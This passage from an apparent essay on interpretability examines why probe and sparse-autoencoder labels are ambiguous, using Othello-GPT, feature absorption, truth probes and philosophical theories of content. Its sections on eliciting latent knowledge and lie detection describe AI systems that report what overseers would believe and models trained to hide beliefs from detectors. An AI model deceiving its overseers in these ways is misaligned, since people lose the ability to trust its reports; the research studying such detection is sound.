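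One response is that a network can have several good explanations. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Sparse autoencoders can divide the same model into fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. But the explanations in the XOR experiment are all at the same level and have the same purpose, so they are harder to reconcile. For example, one may treat a neuron as computing AND while another treats the same neuron as computing OR.

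This may not matter much for SHIFT, which was meant to stop a classifier from relying on gender. The balanced test showed that removing the chosen features did so, whether or not another set would have worked as well. But controlling the output isn't enough to establish what one neuron represents, because it doesn't rule out the other interpretations that fit.

Training a network on more tasks can reduce the number of explanations that fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, then did not change significantly. This fits Shea's expectation that contents are more determinate in more complex systems. But the extra gates used the same two inputs, which already varied independently. For the red-and-square unit, an extra task would distinguish between the candidates only if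 its data included things that are red but not square, or square but not red.

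## Variables that coincide in the interpreter's data

Two variables may vary separately in training but coincide in the interpreter's data. A feature can then look ambiguous only because of the inputs the interpreter chose. Other inputs can separate the variables, as general text did for gender and profession in Marks and colleagues' experiment.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a network. A researcher can divide it into components and ask what each one does, as with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it, as with probes. Coinciding variables cause different problems for the two approaches.

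### How probes and SAEs learn

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations a at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · a + b)

is close to 1 when the label is 1 and close to 0 when it is 0. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The vector w gives a direction in the activations, which the researcher names after the labels.

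An SAE receives activations without labels. It turns each activation vector into a longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Standard training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous activations. Each entry of f corresponds to one dictionary element, which a person or another model labels afterwards.

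The penalty on activations in an SAE's loss favors merging variables that coincide. Suppose a network carries two variables along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present in every example that contains either. Two elements, each with an activation of 1, can reconstruct the sum perfectly, and their activations add up to 2. A single element pointing along the combined direction can reconstruct it equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Merging therefore gives a lower loss, even if the SAE has enough elements to represent both variables separately and the network carries them separately on inputs missing from the data.

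### Black pieces or my pieces

A network trained on the board game Othello shows how the choice of study data can change a label. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the mover's colour. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that receives only a list of moves and learns to predict which moves are legal next. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

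Those probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows how the two sets of labels are related.

| Player to move | Disc | "Black" | "Mine" |
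|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | 0 | 0 |
| White | black | 1 | 0 |
| White | white | 0 | 1 |

An interpreter who studies only positions with black to move sees only the first two rows, where "black" and "mine" are the same labels, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Over all positions, the labels disagree about half the time.

Nanda's informal account of the same discovery, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports that a linear probe trained on only one player's turns was almost perfectly accurate. The probe also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns when Nanda reversed its output. We would expect this if the direction represents "mine", because a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's.

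Representing discs as "mine" or "theirs" also explains why linear probes for colour failed. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then "mine" is m = s · c. On black's turns m = c, and on white's turns m = −c. If black's and white's turns are equally common and independent of the disc's colour, m and c have zero correlation, so a linear probe can't get c from m. A nonlinear probe can recover c by combining m with s. Nanda suggests that the original nonlinear probe did this.

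Nanda and colleagues compared probes at every layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Nonlinear probes for the same labels reached 98.7%, and linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

The same ambiguity can affect a single neuron. Nanda noticed that neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Someone who looked only at odd-numbered moves could reasonably have labelled the neuron by colour. "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" is a simpler description across both kinds of move.

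Changing the activations confirmed that the network uses the directions the probes found. Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for a chosen square and compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. But on black's turns alone, shifting the activations towards "mine" is the same as shifting them towards "black", so this test also needs both players' turns.

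The definition of "mine" leaves a smaller ambiguity. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs on even-numbered ones. In Othello, a player with no legal move must pass, so the opponent moves twice in a row. After a pass, the colour assigned by move number no longer matches the player about to move. Testing the probe on such games could show whether the direction follows the move number or the player about to move.

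### Raising the correlation between concepts

Othello has only two simple sets of labels to compare. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens in language models as two concepts coincide more often in the interpreter's data. They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

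They used the same two language models as Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and kept the models' weights fixed. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 towards 1 in the sentences used to train probes and SAEs. Only the interpreter's data changed, so any change in the results came from the methods, not from what the language models had learned.

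For each concept, the team picked the feature whose activation correlated most closely with it in the training sentences, then measured that correlation again in test sentences where the concepts varied independently. Each method's score was the average of these correlations. A feature that had merged science with positive sentiment would correlate strongly with either concept in the training sentences but less strongly in the test sentences, which included negative sentences about science and positive ones about news.

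The team compared probes with four kinds of SAE. A ReLU SAE is the standard form described above. A Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input. SpADE uses distances from learned points, which lets it capture concepts with more varied geometry. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from differences between the activations for two sentences. The last column below shows how much of the variation in Pythia's activations each SAE reconstructed when the concepts were uncorrelated and when their correlation was 1.

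| Method | Finding concepts as the correlation rose | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Best overall up to 0.9, steady up to 0.5 and then worse | not applicable |
| SpADE | Steady up to 0.5, then worse | 99.7% → 99.5% |
| ReLU SAE | Comparable to or below the better SAEs | 99.6% → 99.7% |
| Top-K SAE | Among the best SAEs overall, but weaker for positive sentiment | 94.2% → 93.6% |
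| SSAE | Steady up to 1.0 | 99.6% → 99.6% |

The reconstruction figures hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only those would not have known that a method was confusing the two concepts.

Even when two variables are highly correlated, there can be many examples where they disagree, which help tell them apart. If two yes-or-no variables are each true half the time and have a correlation of 0.9, they still disagree on 5% of examples, or 5,000 in every 100,000. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with a suitable method, correlated concepts may not be a serious obstacle unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

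The SSAE's advantage comes from the assumption in its underlying theory that each pair of sentences differs in some subset of the concepts. It is trained to describe the difference between two sentences using as few elements as possible. If one pair differs only in sentiment and another only in domain, this training encourages separate elements for sentiment and domain.

Mueller and colleagues note in the same paper that no method can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without assumptions, which seems at first to conflict with the SSAE's success at a correlation of 1. They add that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts differ can be enough. Sparsity alone doesn't seem to be a sufficient assumption. If science and positive sentiment always occurred together, every pair that differed in one would also differ in the other, and one merged element would describe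 the difference more sparsely than two.

The way the sentences were generated may explain the result. The team describes sampling sentiment evenly for sentences outside science, so the data would include positive sentences about news or fantasy. Some pairs would then differ in sentiment but not in whether they were about science. The SSAE could use those pairs to separate the two variables, even though science sentences were always positive.

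### Steering one concept and moving others

The SAEs looked better at separating concepts when the team measured what their elements responded to. Most elements were informative about only one concept, though it generally took about ten elements to predict a concept as well as possible.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each concept, they set the best-matching element to five times its highest activation in training, and used probes on the final layer to see how the evidence for every concept changed. The target concept usually became more likely, but so did concepts that had nothing to do with it, and others became less likely. The team summarised this as

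selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each unrelated concept|

For the ReLU, Top-K and SSAE methods, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the two models and two levels of correlation. A score below 1 means the unrelated concepts together changed more than the target did. A few individual elements had much higher scores.

The pattern was similar at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, so correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. Steering two elements at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the elements didn't interfere with one another either. Mueller and colleagues mention earlier evidence that the elements that detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output.

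If raising the activation of a "science" element also makes the output more positive, this isn't good evidence that the element represents both science and positive sentiment. The element may respond only to science, while later layers produce the change in sentiment. An interpreter needs to test what activates an element as well as what happens when its activation changes.

### How SAEs merge and split variables

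An SAE can also mix variables that coincide only some of the time. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with artificial activations built from two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂. The SAE had only one element, so it could not represent the two directions separately. The element learned d₁ alone when the directions appeared independently, but it learned mostly d₁ with some d₂ when d₂ could appear only with d₁.

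We can calculate roughly how much. In the experiment, d₁ appeared alone in 20% of examples and with d₂ in 5%. If the element points at an angle θ from d₁ towards d₂, the amount of the activations it can reconstruct is

0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, which gives θ ≈ 13°. At that angle, the element's component along d₂ is 0.24 times its component along d₁, close to the ratio of about a quarter that the team observed. An element that partly reconstructs d₂ does better than one that ignores it, so the element reconstructs both directions slightly inaccurately.

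Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. If d₂ usually appears without d₁, the element can instead learn d₁ with a little d₂ subtracted. In SAEs trained on real language models, hedging became less severe as the number of elements increased from 128 to 65,536, but it never disappeared.

Adding more elements can cause a different problem, called feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an element in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A second element was active on "short" and also carried some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this second element affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had little effect if the team first subtracted the "starts with S" part from it.

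Absorption happens because every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. The SAE could activate a separate element for each property, but activating only the "short" element reduces its sparsity penalty. That element then represents both properties, while the other represents "starts with S and isn't *short*". *A is for Absorption* reports the effect in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

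The first element does not activate on "short", but the language model has not lost the information that the word starts with S, which reaches later layers through another element. An interpreter who labels the first element "starts with S" could call the missing activation a mistake, but it results from how the SAE divides the activations. It gives no reason to think that the language model itself has a feature for words that start with S except "short".

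Hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones, so there may be no SAE width that avoids both. Forcing small groups of elements to reconstruct the activations by themselves is meant to reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* found more hedging in SAEs designed this way.

### Beards, neckties and a microscope lens

Coinciding variables also affect directions that researchers calculate from labelled images. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the directions for such concepts are similar. Editing an image with a "necktie" direction could also add a moustache.

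A simple case shows why. Suppose a network adds a vector u to its activations for a beard and a vector v for a necktie, and other differences between faces average out. A common way to find the beard direction is to subtract the average activation for faces without beards from the average for faces with them. The result is

u + [P(necktie | beard) − P(necktie | no beard)] · v

Suppose a beard adds u to a network's activations and a necktie adds v, and an interpreter estimates the "beard" direction by subtracting the mean activation for people without beards from the mean for people with them. If 60% of bearded people and 10% of others wear neckties, the estimate is u + 0.5v. If beards and neckties coincide exactly in the interpreter's data, the estimated directions for both are u + v, even though the network could respond to each separately.

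Erogullari and colleagues adjusted the directions by penalizing pairs that were not perpendicular. The directions became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. But this method needs some photographs that show a beard without a necktie or the reverse. If the beard and necktie labels were identical, we could swap the two directions without changing the loss, so the penalty couldn't determine which one was for beards. The network's own directions also don't have to be perpendicular, since networks often store properties along overlapping directions.

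A probe can assign importance to a variable that the network could not have learned as a cue. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope-lens mark. They then studied it with sets of images in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation increased, the mark's share of the importance that linear probes assigned to all concepts rose to up to 12%, probably because a probe can predict the mark from the classifier's information about melanoma.

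Rane and colleagues' own method measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the others. When several concepts explain the same variation, the method attributes it to the strongest contributor. It assigned the lens mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. This rule works only if one concept explains the activations better than the other, which is impossible when their labels are identical.

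### Coffee and coffins

Labels for SAE elements depend on text in which the candidate variables may rarely occur separately. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, using labels that another language model had written for the elements. An element in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was active on mentions of coffee, but also on the word fragment "coff", including in "coffin".

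They tested the element's effect with a sentence about five people at a funeral that broke off after "lowered the". The model normally continued with text about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the element, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The two words have much the same meaning but different spellings, which fits an element that partly controls the letters of a word.

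In text about drinks and cafés, a response to the fragment "coff" is easy to mistake for a response to coffee. An interpreter can distinguish the two by testing "coffin", which contains the fragment but is unrelated to coffee, and words such as "espresso", which refer to coffee without containing the fragment. Another element, in layer 18, was active on "espresso" and on text about coffee in German and Japanese, so its similar label was much better supported.

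Suppression alone could have been misleading if Ronge and colleagues had tested only sentences about coffee. Removing the layer 29 element might have reduced mentions of coffee there, as the label predicts. The funeral sentence was informative because its context made the fragment a likely output even though the subject wasn't coffee.

### True, or what people would judge true

The most important variables to distinguish may be "this is true" and "people would judge this true". If a method could read the first from a model's activations, people could use it to detect when the model has information they lack, whereas a method that read the second would only reproduce the judgments they would have made anyway.

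*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera video and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. To predict the misleading video, the predictor would have to take account of the tampering. The paper is about how to get that information out of the predictor.

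The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People supply the answers in situations simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into terms people use, and answers from that.
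- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

In the training situations, people are right about the diamond, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

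A person's label always matches their judgement, but it matches the truth only if they are right. Any mistake in the labels therefore makes the human simulator fit better than the direct translator. Careful labelling can at best make the two fit equally well.

The crossed inputs are also harder to use here than in Othello, where a researcher can calculate both "black" and "mine" for any position. The inputs that would separate the candidates are those where people are wrong without realising it, so people can't label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to enlarge the training data, and ways to favour the direct translator when the data don't favour it.

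Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a formal version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables and their causes, and call a variable latent if the person asking about it can't observe it. In their example, an AI system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers didn't observe the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

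An honest system reports what it believes about the sunshine, but another system could report whatever would pass the developers' evaluation. If that evaluation is correct throughout training, both systems get the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even if that feedback is perfect during training.

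The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training will usually produce the dishonest system. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use more than behaviour, such as examining activations. But a probe trained on human judgements could still track either "true" or "judged true", because the labels for the two match wherever people are right.

### Testing what truth probes follow

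Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones, and have tested them on inputs where truth no longer coincides with other variables. In an early test, described in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions of those statements.

The 2026 paper finds that whether probes trained on simple factual statements also work on negated ones depends on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified similar simple statements almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, they classified almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds.

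A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have been right about half the time, so the reversal suggests that the early probes tracked a real variable other than truth. That variable may be whether the things a statement mentions go together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair Paris with France, but only the first is true. Without negated statements in the data, "true" and "pairs things that go together" would coincide. As in Othello, inputs that reversed the relation between the labels exposed the difference.

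A probe that works on negated statements could still be tracking human judgement rather than truth, because people judge simple negated statements correctly too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on basic statements worked well on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. But it cautions that they probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, since language models learn largely by imitating human text.

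Another way to separate the candidates is to give a model a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models that researchers had prompted or further trained to accept false facts. Truth probes often classified these falsehoods as true. The effect was strong for multiple-choice questions and more moderate for conversations. When a prompt encouraged the model to examine its beliefs critically, the effect weakened more for falsehoods introduced by prompting than for those introduced by training.

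These results are evidence against the probes following what is true or what informed people would judge true, since informed people would reject the implanted facts. What the model currently treats as true is a better candidate. But training on a falsehood may also make statements of it more likely or more coherent to the model, and a probe could follow either of those instead.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about likelihood and coherence. It also compares truth with what people believed in a particular historical period. A probe that separated falsehoods people believed then from those they didn't had a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. This suggests that a model can represent the beliefs of a period separately from whatever the truth probe measures.

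Historical errors are useful crossed inputs because people have since discovered them. But that also means we can't use them to tell whether a probe tracks truth or what people would judge true today, since the two coincide for any mistake that everyone now recognises.

Lie detection is a related test, since a lie separates what a model outputs from what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four detectors: two that used activations, one that used the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts led the models to lie.

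Cooney then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hide beliefs, using the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. The detectors based on activations and word probabilities did much worse. The judge was still right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the check favoured beliefs visible in the written reasoning. One possible reason for the drop is that prompted lies come with a prompt that gives the model a motive to lie. A detector could do well on those lies by responding to signs of the motive, then fail on a model that hides a belief without such a prompt.

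## Naturalness and simplicity as ways to break the tie

Interpreters usually label a feature "red" rather than "square, and either large and red or small and blue" if both labels fit the same activations. They may do this because they expect networks to learn simple variables, in which case simplicity is evidence about what the feature represents. A bolder proposal is that the feature represents red *because* red is the simplest or most natural candidate that fits. If so, the classifier's unit could have a definite content even where its causes, history and use are compatible with several candidates.

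### Entrenched predicates

Goodman's own answer to the riddle of grue was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often made predictions with it, or with another predicate that applies to the same things. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but make conflicting predictions, Goodman recommends the one whose predicate is much better entrenched. People have often made predictions with "green" and almost never with "grue," so he would choose "all emeralds are green."

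The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this history might be an accident. W. V. Quine had answered this worry in 1969 by appealing to evolution, but he defended our sense of similarity only as a useful starting point and expected mature sciences to replace it.

Entrenchment rules out strange labels for the classifier's unit, but it gives no reason to prefer "red" to "square", since people have used both words for centuries. It is also unclear why the history of human predictions should determine what a network represents. The network's own history doesn't break the tie either, because every time the classifier succeeded in training by using colour, shape would have given the same answer.

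### Objectively natural properties

In the 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of the language used to describe them. Things that share a natural property resemble one another. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of these. On this view, green is more natural than grue, even for someone who grew up with the word "grue".

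Lewis applied this to meaning. The correct interpretation of a person's words has to fit how they use them, but it also has to assign natural meanings where it can. Natural properties are therefore easier to refer to. Your past sums fit both plus and quus, but you meant plus because it is more natural. Lewis intends this as a fact about meaning, which would hold even if nobody had worked out which interpretation was best.

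Smith, who always forgets to carry, is a harder case. Adding each column and ignoring the carry is also a simple rule, and it fits all of Smith's answers. To conclude that Smith means addition, we would have to say that addition is natural enough to outweigh every wrong answer, and it isn't clear how to measure that.

Lewis's proposal counts against "red or square" as the unit's content, because a red circle and a blue square need not resemble each other. It is less clear whether red or square is more natural. A few geometrical terms define a square, whereas red surfaces reflect light in many different ways and arguably have little in common except their effect on our eyes. By that standard, the proposal might favour "square" even if only colour activates the unit. A defender of the proposal could reply that fit matters more than naturalness here, but would then need to explain how much more.

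### Short descriptions

Another option is to choose the candidate with the shortest description, but which one is shortest depends on the language. For Goodman's speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a longer description than "grue".

The same thing can happen with red and square. As before, an image is "matched" if it shows a red square or a blue circle. The table describes red and square using three different pairs of basic words.

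| Basic words | Description of red | Description of square |
|---|---|---|
| red, square | red | square |
| red, matched | red | red if matched, otherwise not red |
| square, matched | square if matched, otherwise not square | square |

Red and square have equally short descriptions in the first language. Red's description is shorter in the second language, and square's is shorter in the third.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that vocabulary matters less as hypotheses get more complicated. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and then use the word, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of symbols, c, to any description. If two hypotheses differ in length by more than 2c, the same one is shorter in both languages. The exception is when one language can express things the other can't. Someone who had never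 learned differential equations might find Newton's mechanics as unwieldy as the old astronomy of epicycles.

Aaronson accepts that the choice of vocabulary could still matter for a hypothesis as simple as one about the colour of emeralds. Feature labels are usually that simple, and in the table a definition of a few words is enough to reverse which candidate is shorter. Aaronson also compares "grue" to a programming language without multiplication but with a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer would define multiplication and forget the other function. Some terms suit the world better than others, and Aaronson thinks this has more to do with the world than with our concepts, which is something like Lewis's naturalness.

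Scorzato tries to find a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on vocabulary. The difficulty is that we can define a new symbol Ξ so that any theory, however complicated, becomes "Ξ = 0". Scorzato's answer is to restrict what counts as a direct measurement. Its result must be a central value with a single, unbroken range of error around it. (In several dimensions, the range must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

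Suppose we measure an emerald as green, but can't tell whether it was first examined just before or just after t. In terms of colour and time, the possible values form one continuous region. In terms of grue and bleen, the region splits in two, because the emerald is either grue and examined before t, or bleen and examined after t. A defender of grue could accept a larger error to fill the gap, which makes the theory less accurate, or add new measurable quantities, which makes it longer. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that keeps the same logical content and precision of measurement. On this definition, the grue theory is either less accurate or more complex than the green one.

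The restriction also excludes "matched" as a direct measurement alongside colour. If a figure is definitely square but its colour is uncertain, it is either red and matched or blue and unmatched, with nothing in between. But colour and shape can both pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Red is simpler than square when both are described in terms of pixels, because averaging the red values takes a shorter program than finding four equal sides and four right angles. This agrees with the preference for easy cues that experimenters have measured in trained networks. Simplicity can therefore help predict what a typical network is likely to learn, but it doesn't change where a particular unit gets its signal, even if that unit's only source is a shape pathway.

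Short descriptions may be more useful for identifying errors. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 test images exactly as a red detector would, except for three. There are about 166 million ways to choose three images from 1,000, so listing the exceptions takes about 27 bits. If a label that also covers the exceptions needs more than 27 extra bits, "red, with three errors" is the shorter description. However, "square, with errors on all red circles and blue squares" will be longer than "red" in any language with a short word for red. Choosing the shortest description would therefore never identify a square detector with a systematic fault, although Millikan's theory allows one.

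### What explains the coincidence

Some philosophers have combined naturalness with teleosemantics. A frog's internal state might represent flies, food or small dark things, and Martínez discusses a similar case in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. An imaginary creature, Democritus, has a state that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes him eat it. Most such things are peaches, which help him reproduce. Martínez proves that the average benefit is the same whether we describe the state as detecting peaches or orange round things. A ball that triggers the state is a false alarm under the first description and a success under the second, but eating it does Democritus the same harm either way.

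He also questions Millikan's way of stopping contents from becoming too specific. A male hoverfly chases females but can't distinguish fertile ones from infertile ones, so Millikan denies that his internal state carries information about fertility. Suppose that 5% of passing objects are females, that 80% of females are fertile, and that only females trigger the state. The chance that an object is a fertile female rises from 4% to 80% when the state is active, so on a common definition of information, the state carries information about fertile females.

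Martínez solves this by asking why the properties occur together. Selection could favour Democritus's state only because a detectable property (orange and round) kept occurring with a useful one (nutritious), and they kept occurring together because peaches reproduce. Martínez adopts the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that a natural kind is a cluster of properties held together by some mechanism, and concludes that the state represents peach, the kind that explains the coincidence. If a cardboard orange triggers the state, the state misrepresents it. By the same reasoning, the corresponding state in a frog that eats only flies represents fly.

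Larger mechanisms may also keep the same properties together. If the whole Earth regulated itself, for example, that would help maintain the properties of peaches, but also those of the Earth's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism that maintains the smallest set of properties.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that this theory doesn't exclude nearer causes, such as the pattern of light on the eye. The theory also has trouble with properties such as red, which may not be natural kinds in Boyd's sense. Artiga starts with Millikan's theory, which gives a set of properties that explain why the user of the signal succeeded. Artiga takes the content to be whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. For a dragonfly that eats only mosquitoes, being a mosquito explains why its prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being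 small doesn't explain why the prey is nutritious. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and being H₂O explains why the water is liquid and cools as it evaporates.

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects, and the presence of one kind doesn't explain the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the dragonfly's state then represents something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", so even this theory leaves some contents disjunctive.

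Both theories work best on a network when something connects the coinciding variables. Suppose a classifier learns to distinguish stop signs from round blue signs. Regulations make stop signs both red and octagonal, so "stop sign" explains why the colour and shape occur together. If a unit's content is "stop sign", its activation by a red octagonal table is an error.

By contrast, suppose color and shape coincide in the images of red squares and blue circles only because of how someone sampled them. Neither property causes the other, and no natural kind explains the link. Martínez requires a connection that isn't due to chance, so his conditions don't assign the unit a content. But he doesn't claim that they cover every representation.

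On Artiga's theory, the answer depends on how the images were labelled. If someone labelled them by shape, the later layers succeeded because the images showed squares, so the content is "square", as on Millikan's theory. If the labels came from two folders, colour and shape might both belong in the set. Neither explains the other, and Artiga suggests that in such cases the content is the whole set. The unit would then represent "red and square", and activating on a red circle would be an error even if only colour affected the unit's activation.

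### Patterns that people don't notice

A label that seems natural to people may be wrong about a network. In an example that Buckner discusses, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against many researchers' view that such mistakes came from noise that networks had learned from their training data. Networks trained only on images altered in this way also did well on new, ordinary images. When the team removed the patterns responsible for the mistakes from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

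Ordinary images contain patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't see. One of these patterns might coincide with pandas in all the photographs an interpreter has. An interpreter who chose the most natural label for a unit would then choose "panda" even if the unit responds only to the pattern.

According to Buckner, patterns like this might be real properties that we lack the senses or concepts to notice, just as some birds see differences in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Or they might be artifacts, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the method of processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reveals where a light source is, but nothing in the scene has the shape of the flare. Buckner suggests studying which design choices produce each kind of pattern, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether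 changing it has the effects we would expect if it were a real property.

Lewis could accept that a property is natural even though people can't see it, but naturalness would then be less useful to an interpreter choosing among familiar words.

### Whether networks converge on the same variables

If very different networks learned the same variables, those variables might provide a standard of naturalness that didn't depend on human vision or language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of its arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer options.

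"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" bases its main evidence on comparing which inputs have similar activations in each network. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, it measures how many of the 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations are also among the 10 nearest in a language model's. The overlap was larger for better language models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also tended to be more alike.

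Several 2026 papers questioned these measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The expected score on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all pairs of inputs, grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs, even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs.

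To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only similarity well above these shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly match in which inputs are close neighbours, but that there is little evidence that they match in the overall arrangement or even in the distances between neighbours.

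The neighbour results also depend on the size of the dataset. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset, which suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

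In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms. They argue that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction after the correction, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. They also think at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found occurs because 10 neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger dataset.

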